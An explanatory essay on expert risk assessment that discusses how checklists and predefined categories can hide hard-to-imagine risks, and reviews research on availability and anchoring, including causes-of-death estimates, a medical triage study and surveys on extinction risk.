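# Anchoring, availability and predefined categories in expert risk assessment

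## How experts assess risk, and the argument that lists hide risks

Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong with a plan, a workplace or a machine, how likely each failure is, how much harm it would do, and which failures deserve attention first. Engineers do it for reactors and spacecraft, governments for pandemics, and employers for kitchens and building sites. They usually work from a list, such as a checklist from an earlier project, a diagram of known causes of failure, last year's risk register, or a published classification. These lists consist of predefined categories, which are kinds of risk chosen before the assessment starts. Lists save time and guard against forgetting, but assessors who work through them could overlook the risks they leave out, which may well be the hardest to imagine. Psychologists began to study this possibility in the 1970s.

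### The steps of a risk assessment

*Steps needed to manage risk*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), starts with identifying hazards. A restaurant kitchen manager following it would walk round the kitchen, talk to the cooks, read the accident book, and write down hazards such as water on the tiles by the dishwasher, hot oil in the fryer, and bleach under the sink.

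Next she estimates how likely each of these is to hurt someone, and how badly. Safety professionals separate the hazard from the risk. *Understanding risk assessment*, a beginner's guide from the Institution of Occupational Safety and Health (IOSH), explains the difference using a wet floor. The water is the hazard because it could make someone slip, and the risk is the likelihood of a slip combined with its seriousness. Blocking off the wet patch lowers the likelihood, while mopping it up removes the hazard.

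The manager then ranks the hazards she has found and decides which to spend money on first. Slips may happen every month and leave bruises, whereas a fryer fire may happen once in decades and kill someone. Finally, she repairs the leaking dishwasher and buys a fire blanket. HSE requires employers of five or more people to record their significant findings, and tells all employers to review their controls when the staff, process or equipment changes.

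Larger organisations follow the same steps but give them more formal names. Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021), the Malaysian edition of the international standard IEC 31010, calls them risk identification, risk analysis and risk evaluation. Risk treatment comes after these.

The manager can use a list when identifying risks. IOSH, for example, sorts hazards into six common groups, starting with mechanical ones such as the moving parts of machines, and she could go through the groups asking what in her kitchen belongs to each. Most of the later procedure depends on the risks she names at this point. The previous edition of the standard, Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2011), defines analysis as working out consequences and probabilities for *identified* risk events. Suppose a blocked flue lets carbon monoxide from the boiler collect in the storeroom. If neither the list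 nor her own thinking brings the flue to her attention, she will not estimate the risk, rank it or have the flue repaired, however carefully she estimates everything else. Some protection does work without an entry on the list, such as good ventilation against gases nobody thought about, and the 2011 edition allows for analysing how vulnerable a system is when the assessors cannot name the specific event.

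### Checklists, fault trees, registers and taxonomies

Checklists are the simplest kind of list. *Checklists / Questionnaires* (2022), a guide from Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH), describes them as standardised questionnaires for recording risks systematically. They spare a tired assessor from having to recall every item. Their questions mostly come from workshops and brainstorming sessions, so later users inherit whatever gaps those sessions left. TUHH prefers closed questions to open ones because the answers are easier to evaluate, but a closed question such as "Is the extinguisher in date?" leaves no room for an answer its writer did not foresee.

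A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into the events that could cause it. The analyst starts from one unwanted event at the top and works backwards, joining causes with logical gates. Below an AND gate, every cause must occur for the failure to pass upward; below an OR gate, one is enough. Say the restaurant's cold store warms up overnight if the mains power fails AND either the backup generator does not start OR its fuel tank is empty. Give each of the three faults a 10% chance over a year and treat them as independent. The chance of spoiled food is then

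0.1 × (0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01) = 0.019,

or about 2%. Now add a fault the analyst left out: someone leaves the door open, which has a 1% chance and is sufficient by itself. The chance becomes 1 − (0.981 × 0.99), about 0.029, half as high again. There was no mistake in the arithmetic on the original tree. It had a branch missing.

Fault trees are good for showing how faults combine and which of them contributes most to a failure, and therefore where a safety budget should go. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recommends them for this, but warns that a fault tree does not model all possible causes of failure and covers only the faults that the analyst judges realistic. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) makes the same point about nuclear power, where direct experience of accidents was too scarce to supply the numbers and analysts relying on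 "educated intuition" had to decide which branches to include. Critics of reactor safety studies therefore worried that analysts had omitted important pathways to failure and so made the risk look smaller than it was. The paper's examples include a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which damaged all five emergency core cooling systems together because their control cables ran close to one another. An analyst who treated the five systems as independent would multiply their small failure probabilities and get a far smaller probability of losing all five.

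Risk registers support accountability by recording known risks and the actions people have taken on them, so that a regulator or a new manager can see who knew what and who was supposed to fix it. They also make different risks comparable if every entry has the same kind of score. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites the United Kingdom's National Risk Register, whose compilers score threats from pandemics to cyber attacks on common scales and plot them on one grid of likelihood against impact. A register begins as the output of an assessment, but once assessors start updating last year's register, it works as a list of predefined categories.

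Taxonomies classify risks into types and subtypes, mainly to make them comparable. The MIT AI Risk Repository, for example, is a database of 1,725 risks from artificial intelligence, gathered from 74 existing frameworks. Its taxonomy sorts most of them into 24 subdomains. A survey that asks hundreds of people which risks are worst needs a taxonomy like this, because otherwise each person would be answering about a slightly different set of risks.

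Professional guidance recommends these tools for different steps. Standards Malaysia rates checklists and taxonomies as strongly applicable to identifying risks but not applicable to analysing or evaluating them, and it rates fault trees as strongest for likelihood. The standard therefore recommends lists most for the step that determines which risks get estimated, although they contribute least to the estimates.

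### Elicitation and the Delphi study

When there are few records of past failures, assessors ask experts for their judgements. Elicitation is a set procedure for obtaining these judgements. Touzet and colleagues recommend formal protocols, training that helps experts match their stated probabilities to how often events actually happen, and panels diverse enough for individual biases to average out.

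A Delphi study gathers expert judgements in rounds. The experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. The organisers send the answers back to the whole panel, and each expert may then revise. The rounds continue until the panel comes close to agreement, or for a number of rounds that the organisers set in advance. Anonymity keeps famous or outspoken experts from deciding the outcome. Standards Malaysia adds that an expert who keeps giving an unusual answer may have important information that the others lack.

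Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study with 272 experts in three monthly rounds from September to November 2025. The experts rated the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy, which the organisers had adopted before the first round. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and could give reasons. In the later rounds, the experts saw the spread of answers and the anonymous comments. Organisers of a Delphi study can instead use the first round to ask experts what the risks are. When they fix the categories beforehand, anonymity and revision can improve the ratings while doing little to improve the list of risks.

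### Missing a risk and misjudging one

Two well-known psychological effects are relevant to the ratings. Availability is judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to be pulled toward a number they saw or considered first. As defined here, both effects concern estimates of something already under consideration. What is on the list is a separate matter, and an assessor free of both effects could still never ask about the flue.

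The restaurant manager can therefore fail in two ways. She may never think of carbon monoxide, or she may write it down, decide that it is next to impossible, and put it at the bottom of the list. Nothing gets repaired in either case, and after an accident the two failures may look alike from outside. But an inspector can read a low rating, dispute it and ask for the evidence, whereas she can notice a missing entry only if she happens to think of the flue herself. Better data and better-trained judges help with a bad estimate, but only a wider search helps with a missing risk.

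A list can also hide risks that it includes. Saeri and colleagues concede that their broad categories may have masked distinctions within them. Their "weapons and cyberattacks" category covers everything from states' autonomous weapons programmes to a lone individual misusing an off-the-shelf system, so an expert may rate it without considering the version that matters. Their list of 24 risks also included harm to AI systems themselves, but none of the ten areas of harm on the severity scale covered it. Experts were instructed to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust, which many found difficult. The researchers left those ratings out of their main figures and cautioned against reading the low scores as a judgement that the risk is unimportant.

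### The argument in four premises

The worry about lists concerns missed risks, and it goes as follows.

1. Assessors who work from a list attend mainly to what is on it.
2. They do not correct for what it omits.
3. The risks that lists tend to omit are the ones that are hard to imagine.
4. Without the list, or with another method, assessors would find more of those risks.

Therefore lists hide risks that are hard to imagine.

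Narrow attention would do little damage if assessors compensated for it. An analyst who knows that a fault tree is incomplete can assign a large share of the probability to the catch-all category "all other problems", and an organisation can set money aside for surprises. Psychologists have tested whether people actually compensate in this way, using a fault tree of reasons why a car will not start.

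A good checklist can include risks that its user would not have imagined, because it can draw on the experience of thousands of people. Once a freak accident has happened somewhere, it can be added to the list, even if no single manager would have thought of it. HSE sends employers to their accident records for this reason, since the records help identify less obvious hazards. But the people who write lists can only include what they have experienced or thought of. The claim that lists omit what is hard to imagine is therefore more plausible for risks that have not yet happened to anyone, and for new technologies, which have short accident records.

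The argument depends mostly on premise 4, because "hide" implies a comparison. A list that omits the flue hides it only if the manager would have thought of the flue without the list or found it by another method. If she would have missed it anyway, the list is merely incomplete, and it can still be far better than having no list.

In a hypothetical example, the kitchen has 50 hazards that matter, 40 of which are on a standard checklist. With the checklist, the manager finds all 40 but none of the other 10, so her coverage, the share of relevant risks she identifies, is 80%. Working from a blank page, she finds 18 of the common hazards and 2 of the unusual ones, so her coverage is 40%. The checklist doubles her coverage but hides two unusual hazards she would otherwise have found. Whether that trade is a good one depends on what those two hazards are, since missing carbon monoxide would matter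 much more than missing a chipped tile.

She might also avoid the trade-off by writing down her own ideas before opening the checklist. Evidence against using lists alone or first therefore does not yet show that lists are unhelpful in general. A fair test would give similar people the same amount of time with and without the list, and would count unusual risks separately from the total. It would also need someone who knows the full set of hazards to score the results. An experienced inspector can come close to knowing every hazard in a kitchen. But nobody knows the full set of novel hazards, which the assessors lack the knowledge or concepts to describe, and another method may do no better than the list at finding them.

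## Availability: judging a risk by what comes to mind

A restaurant manager who has written "carbon monoxide" on her list still has to decide how likely it is to hurt someone. She has no statistics for kitchens like hers, so she recalls accidents she has seen or heard about. Several burns and a dozen falls come to mind but no poisonings, so she gives the gas a low score. She is relying on availability, which Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* as one of a few shortcuts people use to judge frequency and probability.

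Judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind often works, because people meet common events more often than rare ones and remember them better. It goes wrong when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, occurs more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, and the typical estimate was that a letter came first twice as often as third. Words that start with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place, such as "lake".

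### Recalling cases and imagining them

"Coming to mind" can mean how many cases a person recalls, how easily she could recall cases if she tried, or how easily she can imagine a case she has never come across. These often go together, but the manager may remember no fryer fire and still picture one instantly. She can't remember a carbon monoxide leak either, and she can't easily picture one because the gas has no colour or smell.

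Tversky and Kahneman played people recorded lists of 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Listeners asked to write down the names recalled an average of 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the rest. Another 99 listeners judged whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. The experiment does not show whether they were influenced by how many names they recalled or by how easily the names came to mind, because fame probably increases both. People can judge how easily they could recall examples without actually recalling them. When participants had seven seconds to estimate how many items in a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could list in two minutes, their estimates rose and fell almost exactly with the numbers other participants listed.

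To study imagination, Tversky and Kahneman used a problem with no past cases to remember. They asked participants how many different committees of a given size a group of ten people could form. For committees of two, the answer is (10 × 9) / 2 = 45. It is also 45 for committees of eight, because choosing eight people to serve is the same as choosing two to leave out. The number peaks at 252 for committees of five, but participants' estimates generally fell as the committees got larger. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to small committees being easier to construct mentally. Ten people divide into five separate pairs, while any two committees of eight share at least six members and are hard to tell apart.

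If people judge the number of ways a machine could fail as they judged the number of possible committees, they will underrate failures that are hard to imagine, even when their memories aren't misleading. But machines are very different from committees, and all the experiments in the 1973 paper used questions with countable answers.

### Forty-one causes of death

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) is the best-known study of availability and risk. It covered 41 causes of death in the United States, from smallpox, which no longer killed anyone there, to heart disease. The researchers showed 106 pairs of these causes to 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation whose members they considered among the best-informed local citizens. Participants said which cause in each pair was more likely to kill a randomly chosen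 American in the next year, and how many times more likely. The researchers told other students that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, then asked them to estimate the yearly deaths from each of the other 40 causes.

Participants had a fair idea of which causes of death were more common, and could usually pick the more common of two when it killed at least twice as many people as the other. But they made some very large mistakes. Only 20% of the students knew that strokes killed more people than all accidents combined, and on average the students thought accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes. Most of them also believed that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, though asthma killed about 20 times as many.

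The table compares some of the students' estimates with the official figures. The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few extreme answers. The last column gives the number of deaths that the local newspaper in Eugene, Oregon, reported on 184 days in 1975.

| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate | Deaths in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 0 |
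| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 4 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 12 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 49 |

Students overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. They also gave very different estimates for equally common causes. Their average estimate for homicide was less than half the true number, but still about twice what they tended to give for a cause of that frequency. Their estimate for diabetes was about a third of what they tended to give for a cause that common. By the same comparison, they overestimated deaths from car crashes, floods, tornadoes and cancer, and underestimated deaths from tuberculosis, asthma and heart disease.

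Lichtenstein and colleagues attribute these differences largely to drama, since floods and murders are more sensational than diabetes. They also suggest that people underrate causes they mostly know in a non-fatal form. Nearly everyone has met someone with asthma, but the people who come to mind are alive, so a very familiar hazard can still seem harmless. Lightning does not fit the drama explanation well, because it is highly dramatic and yet students underrated it relative to the trend.

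The pattern of the errors deserves more weight than their exact size. Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983), in *Judged Lethality*, asked people about causes of death in four formally equivalent ways. The order of the causes stayed similar, but the absolute estimates varied greatly with the wording. The table is therefore weak evidence that students believed botulism killed 379 people a year.

### Newspapers and the direction of cause

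The Eugene newspaper reported nearly ten times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was the more common cause of death. Slovic and colleagues summarise a 1979 follow-up in which Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic studied two newspapers on opposite coasts. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide did, but the papers ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about diseases, and the homicide articles tended to be more than twice as long. Public Health Post's *Death Watch* reports a similar skew in *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* from 1999 to 2016. Terrorism and homicide made up a far larger share of coverage than of deaths, while heart disease, cancer and diabetes made up a far smaller share.

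Combs and Slovic found a correlation of about 0.70 between the number of deaths people estimated for a cause and the number newspapers reported. Part of this correlation could have arisen because common causes of death get both more reports and higher estimates. The partial correlations, which remove what each measure shares with the official death rate, were 0.89 for one newspaper and 0.85 for the other. So among causes that kill equally often, people gave higher estimates to the ones newspapers covered more.

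This does not prove that newspapers cause the misjudgements. Editors may print what readers already worry about, and Slovic and colleagues point out that the journalism literature contains many examples of influence in each direction. Drama could also explain both the coverage and the misjudgements. Newspapers would report a tornado because it is dramatic, and people would remember it just as well if they had heard about it from a neighbour. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to change what people read and see whether their estimates changed too.

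### When memory is a good guide

Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, repeated the pairs task in Berlin with German death statistics. Their 45 students chose correctly 71% of the time, close to the 74% in the original study. The researchers objected that psychologists had mostly used availability to explain errors after the fact, without saying what it predicted, so they turned it into two separate predictions.

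The researchers tested two explanations for people's choices. The first was that people count the cases they can recall, so the researchers asked another 40 people to write down how many deaths from each cause they could remember among family, friends and acquaintances. The second was that people judge by how easily each cause comes to mind. The researchers estimated this ease by counting how often German newspapers mentioned dying of each cause, reasoning that people process familiar words more fluently. They also tested both explanations on lists of cancers and infectious diseases. Recalled cases predicted people's choices clearly better than ease did, except for cancers.

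Recalled cases also matched the true frequencies fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.77 for the mixed causes of death, 0.61 for cancers and 0.43 for infections. Newspaper mentions did worse, particularly for infections, at 0.23. Acquaintances are a small sample, but they aren't selected for their news value. In *How Do People Judge Risks*, Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012) later found that cases in Basel students' own social circles predicted their judgements best overall, and that encounters in the media mattered very little. This is evidence against newspapers as the main source of the errors. Dread played a larger part when the researchers asked how much public money should go to saving one person from each cause, which is closer to what an organisation does when it sets priorities.

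Hertwig and colleagues also doubt that the overestimation of rare causes is a psychological bias. When two measures agree imperfectly, items that are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other, an effect called regression to the mean. This would make estimates too high for the rarest causes and too low for the most common ones even if people's errors were random. The researchers showed that the pattern reverses when one predicts the official figures from the estimates. They think random variation explains a substantial part of the errors, but not all.

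A model in which people know the true frequencies and merely pull them toward the average can never predict that most people will choose the wrong cause in a pair, because it keeps the causes in the right order. Yet most people chose the wrong cause in 199 of the 736 pairs in the first two studies. The count of recalled cases predicted 162 of these errors, but it also predicted a wrong majority in 74 pairs where most people were right. Over all the pairs, the two models did about equally well. The evidence for availability therefore comes mainly from the mistakes people make about particular causes, and much less from the general tendency to overrate rare ones.

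Memory is a poor guide to very rare risks even when nothing distorts it. Someone who knows 200 people and looks back over ten years should be able to recall about two deaths from a cause that kills one person in 1,000 each year. If the cause kills one in a million, the expected number is 0.002, so she will almost certainly recall none, just as she would if it killed one in a billion. She cannot distinguish these last two risks from memory, although one is a thousand times the other and the difference may matter a great deal to a risk assessor.

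### Warnings and expertise

Telling people about the problem made little or no difference in two experiments by Lichtenstein and colleagues. In the first, they told 30 students that publicity, memorable cases and ease of imagining distort such judgements, and asked them not to let these factors influence their answers. These students did no better than 22 others who received no warning. In the second, they showed students earlier participants' answers to 19 badly misjudged pairs and asked them to improve on these. Students who also received an explanation of the likely causes, with worked examples, improved 53.8% of the answers, compared with 52.4% for those who did not. Someone who knows that a memory may be misleading still does not know the right number. Other research that Lichtenstein and colleagues cite suggests that working hard to produce specific examples before estimating helps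 somewhat.

Being generally well informed helped only a little. The League members chose correctly in 77% of cases, compared with 71% for the students, and the two groups' answers departed from the trend in nearly the same places (correlation 0.90).

Specialists in risk do better on some questions. Pachur and colleagues cite Slovic's conclusion that experts' risk judgements correlate highly with technical estimates of yearly deaths. But such estimates exist only for hazards with a record or an accepted model, and experts may simply know the figures. Expertise helps less when there are no figures to look up. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges contained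 it. This shows that experts who had to go beyond their data were overconfident, though it does not show that availability was the cause.

Tversky and Kahneman report two more relevant studies. In a 1966 study by the psychologist Lawrence Phillips, six editors of a student publication judged where pairs of letters fell in the words of their own writing. They wrongly thought that more words began with "re" than ended with it. Loren and Jean Chapman studied a test in which psychologists interpret patients' drawings of people. They showed untrained judges drawings labelled with the symptoms of invented patients, and the judges greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients had drawn peculiar eyes. Clinicians shared this belief without good evidence, and may have come to it in the same way, by noticing the cases that matched an association they already had.

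A doctor's memory can also mislead by supplying the wrong group of patients. Tversky and Kahneman imagine a clinician who wonders whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide. He remembers patients who did, nearly all of them severely depressed, and concludes that the danger is high. If he remembers 20 such patients, 18 of them severely depressed, but has treated 600 severely depressed patients in all, the proportion he needs is 18 out of 600, or 3%, not 18 out of 20. To estimate it, he would have to recall hundreds of patients who did not attempt suicide. The example is hypothetical, but Tversky and Kahneman add that they know of no reason to think stockbrokers or political analysts are less prone to such errors.

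### Events outside anyone's experience

The geographer Robert Kates studied how people who manage property on flood plains think about floods, and called them "prisoners of their experience". Recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they thought worth worrying about. Kates blamed much of the difficulty in improving flood control on people's inability to imagine floods that had never happened. A manager like this may put flooding at the top of his risk register but still rate it by the last flood.

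Personal experience is a poor basis for judging the risk of extreme floods because they are rare. If a severe flood has a 1% chance of occurring each year, someone who has worked on the plain for 20 years has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of never having seen one, so most managers will have none to remember. After a disaster, people may instead overestimate the risk for a time. Slovic and colleagues note that purchases of earthquake insurance rise sharply after a quake and then fall steadily as memories fade, even though a quake having passed is not a good reason to drop the cover.

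When past events seem irrelevant, people can imagine stories of how an event might come about. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people then judge the event's likelihood by how plausible the stories are, or by how hard it was to think of any. If no reasonable story comes to mind, the event seems close to impossible. They also suspect that people consider only the simplest stories, in which one obvious thing changes and everything else stays the same, and that one compelling story can keep people from thinking of others. The ten studies in their paper did not test these conjectures. If the conjectures are right, an assessor may rate a hazard on her checklist as negligible because she cannot see how it would happen.

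### Vivid risks that people overrate

A hazard can also seem more likely than it is because it is easy to imagine. Slovic and colleagues warn that merely discussing an improbable hazard may make it more memorable, and so make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence. Their example is recombinant DNA research, in which scientists combine genetic material from different organisms. In the 1970s leading researchers in the field drew attention to a remote risk of contamination by newly created organisms. The public at first praised them for acting responsibly. Then speculation grew, the most frightening scenarios got the widest publicity, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. The scientists soon regretted raising the risk.

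A team that spends an hour in a risk workshop working out how a disaster might unfold may likewise come to think the disaster more likely, even though its members have learned nothing new about how often such disasters happen. Tversky and Kahneman expect this particularly with very bad outcomes, because people dwell on them.

It is harder to show that people overestimate a speculative risk than a familiar one. Lichtenstein and colleagues could compare people's estimates of tornado deaths with the recorded number. No such record existed for engineered organisms, and Slovic and colleagues list recombinant DNA among the hazards too new to assess from direct experience. Their view that the public overreacted depends on experts' judgement that the risk was remote, which the experts could not check against a record of past accidents.

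## Anchoring: estimates that stay near a starting number

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to stay near the number the estimator started from. For example, a restaurant manager updating last year's risk register sees that her predecessor gave a fryer fire a 2% chance per year. The fryer is older now, so she raises the figure to 3%. If her predecessor had written 10%, she might have thought it too high and settled on 8%, even though the fryer is the same.

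*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) demonstrated anchoring with a wheel of fortune, spun in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10, and 45 in the group that started from 65. The 55-point difference in starting numbers produced a 20-point difference in median estimates, about 36% as large. The article does not give the size of the groups or the spread of their answers, so the 36% is a rough guide.

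Participants saw the number come from a wheel, so they had no reason to think it was evidence about the United Nations. But whoever wrote a score in a risk register may have known something about the risk. The manager is right to move towards her predecessor's 2% if he had inspected the fryer. She makes an error only if she moves further than his knowledge justifies, and an observer can't easily tell whether she has.

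People can also supply their own anchors. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Students had time for only the first few steps. Multiplying the first three numbers gives 336 in descending order and 6 in ascending order, and both groups extrapolated much too little from there.

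### Three explanations

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. People start at the number, move in the direction they believe is right, and stop too soon. Someone coming down from 65% stops at 45%, and someone going up from 10% stops at 25%.

Other psychologists have suggested selective retrieval. To decide whether the figure is above or below 65%, people ask themselves whether 65% could be right. This brings to mind facts that fit a high number, such as the size of the continent, and they base their estimate on those facts. The number may also distort the response scale. After thinking about 65%, a person may feel that 25% is tiny, and write 45% to express the same vague belief ("a fair number, but less than half") that someone else would express as 25%.

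Changing the units after showing the number would help separate these explanations. Suppose people consider whether the African share of United Nations members is above or below 65%, and then estimate how many African countries are members. Their count should also go up if the wheel affected which facts they had in mind, but stay about the same if it affected only how they use percentages.

The multiplication result supports insufficient adjustment as the explanation, since people have no facts about 8 × 7 × 6 to recall selectively. The United Nations result fits all three explanations. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect, so they probably didn't stop adjusting out of laziness. They may not have known how much further to adjust.

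### Combined faults and narrow ranges

Anchoring matters for risk assessment even when nobody has written a number down, because assessors often start from the chance that one part fails and work towards the chance that the whole system fails. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study by Bar-Hillel in which people chose between bets on drawing marbles from bags. One bet was on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, a 50% chance. Another was on drawing red seven times in a row, replacing the marble each time, from a bag that was 90% red, a chance of 0.9⁷, or 48%. A third was on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, a chance of 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%.

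Most people preferred to bet on seven reds in a row over the single draw, and on the single draw over at least one red in seven, so they chose the less likely event both times. Tversky and Kahneman thought people started from the 90% or 10% chance of red on each draw and did not move far enough from it.

A project that succeeds only if every stage goes well is like the bet on seven reds in a row, and Tversky and Kahneman expect people to overestimate its chance of success. A machine that stops when any one part fails is like the bet on at least one red. If it has 100 parts, each with an independent 1% chance of failing in a year, the chance of a stoppage that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An engineer who starts from 1% and adjusts upward by feel is unlikely to get close to that. Using a fault tree prevents this mistake for the faults it includes, because she has to calculate the combined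 probability.

Anchoring may also make experts too sure of their estimates. Analysts often ask an expert for a range instead of a single figure, such as a low and a high value with a 98% chance that the truth lies between them. The truth should then fall outside about 2% of such ranges, but Tversky and Kahneman report that in most studies it fell outside about 30%. Both novices and experienced judges made their ranges too narrow, and rewards for accuracy did not eliminate the error. Tversky and Kahneman think this happens partly because people start with a best guess and do not move far enough from it in either direction.

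They tested this by asking about 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Beijing, in two ways. One group named a value that they thought had only a 10% chance of being too high, or of being too low. A second group saw the first group's median answers and gave the odds that each was above the true value. If the two ways of asking were equivalent, the second group should have given odds of about 9 to 1, but their median was 3 to 1. The first group was overconfident, since events they had given a 10% chance happened 24% of the time. The second group was underconfident, giving an average chance of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the first group started from a best guess, and the second from even odds or the value in the question.

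So neither way of asking is neutral, but people who run expert surveys still have to choose between them. Forecasting tournaments commonly divide the possible values into fixed ranges and ask for the probability of each, as Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) note in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*. The alternative is to fix the probability and ask for the value. In its 2023 survey of AI researchers, the research group AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent to a version with fixed years or a version with fixed probabilities, according to its *FAQ*. Random assignment lets the organisers measure the effect of the format, though it doesn't remove it.

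### The medical use of the word

Doctors use "anchoring" more loosely, for settling on an early diagnosis and failing to consider others. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) covers 108,019 visits to the emergency departments of American veterans' hospitals between 2011 and 2018 by patients who had heart failure and were short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blood clot in the lungs. Before the doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse recorded the reason for the visit. The nurse's note mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of cases, although all the patients had it.

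After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that doctors tested 8.8% of patients for a clot when the note mentioned heart failure, and 13.4% when it did not. Patients who had the test waited about 15 minutes longer for it if the note mentioned heart failure. Doctors also found clots during the visit in fewer of the patients whose notes mentioned heart failure, 0.08% compared with 0.23%. But within 30 days, doctors had diagnosed clots in almost the same proportion of each group, 1.2% and 1.1%. It looks as though both groups had clots about equally often, but doctors found them later when the note mentioned heart failure.

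The 30-day figures are evidence against the objection that nurses mention heart failure when it is the most likely cause, so that doctors are right to test less. The margin of error is wide enough that patients whose nurses mentioned heart failure could have had about a fifth fewer clots, but doctors tested them about a third less often. Ly and colleagues cannot rule out that the patients themselves persuaded the doctors by blaming their heart, or that nurses knew things the records omit. They also think this bias accounts for only a small part of all delayed diagnoses.

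This is good evidence about experts at work, but not about numerical anchoring, because the nurse's note contained no number for an estimate to stay near. The doctors looked for one explanation and were slower to look for another. An assessor who considers only the categories on her list does something similar, and people sometimes say that the list has "anchored" her. Experiments with wheels of fortune cannot show that this happens, so the claim needs separate evidence, including experiments on fixation, in which people see examples and then produce ideas that resemble them.

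Ly and colleagues suggest giving doctors the patient's symptoms instead of a diagnosis. The equivalent for numerical estimates would be to give the assessor last year's inspection findings without the scores.

### Extinction risk in percentages and in odds

Numerical anchors should matter most when people have little other information, as when they estimate the chance that humanity will die out. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on such questions. The participants were specialists in the various risks and "superforecasters", generalists with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview in which Karger, the institute's research director, describes the results.

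The public first answered in percentages. The institute then went back to the same people, gave them the known probabilities of about ten other events, many of them rare, and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". One example was the chance of being killed by lightning, about 1 in 300,000.

| Who answered | Extinction by 2100, any cause | Extinction by 2100, caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
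| Specialists | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public, in percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Public, as 1 in X, after examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's estimate of the risk of extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, and its estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. Nothing respondents read between the two surveys was about extinction. A government might spend billions on prevention if it took the first estimates seriously, but would have little reason to spend anything if it believed the second.

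These people probably had a vague sense that extinction was improbable but did not know which number expressed it, and did not change their minds as much as their answers suggest. This fits the response-scale explanation of anchoring better than the other two. Karger says that people who give a low probability often do not know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. His example is Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a journalist asked her how likely AI was to cause human extinction, she said that she had to be an optimist and put it at about 15%.

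The institute changed both the format and the examples, so the effect of each cannot be separated. Percentages may have kept the first answers high, because people tend to think in whole numbers and the lowest whole percentage above zero is 1%. The examples may have pulled the second answers down. In a follow-up, the institute removed the least likely examples, and several respondents chose the lowest probability that remained. Karger is unsure whether they were badly calibrated or were trying to say that the risk was very small. If they meant that the risk was very small, the numbers they chose depended more on the list of examples than on how likely they thought extinction was.

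Some respondents could also have misunderstood the "1 in X" format and written a larger X to express a larger risk. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) advises against using this format to compare risks, since readers may look at the size of the second number and take 1 in 700 to be more likely than 1 in 500.

Still, examples can improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez, the host, how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. He then told her the figure for lightning, 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that fatal allergies were probably more common than fatal lightning strikes and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000. She went past the lightning figure because she compared it with other things she knew, whereas an anchored person would have moved towards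 it and stopped short.

That is one person answering one question, and Karger did not know whether examples help on average. But early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking about rare events produce more accurate answers than others. Researchers can check answers about stings and lightning against death records, but they would have to assume that a method that works for these accidents also works for extinction, where no such check is possible.

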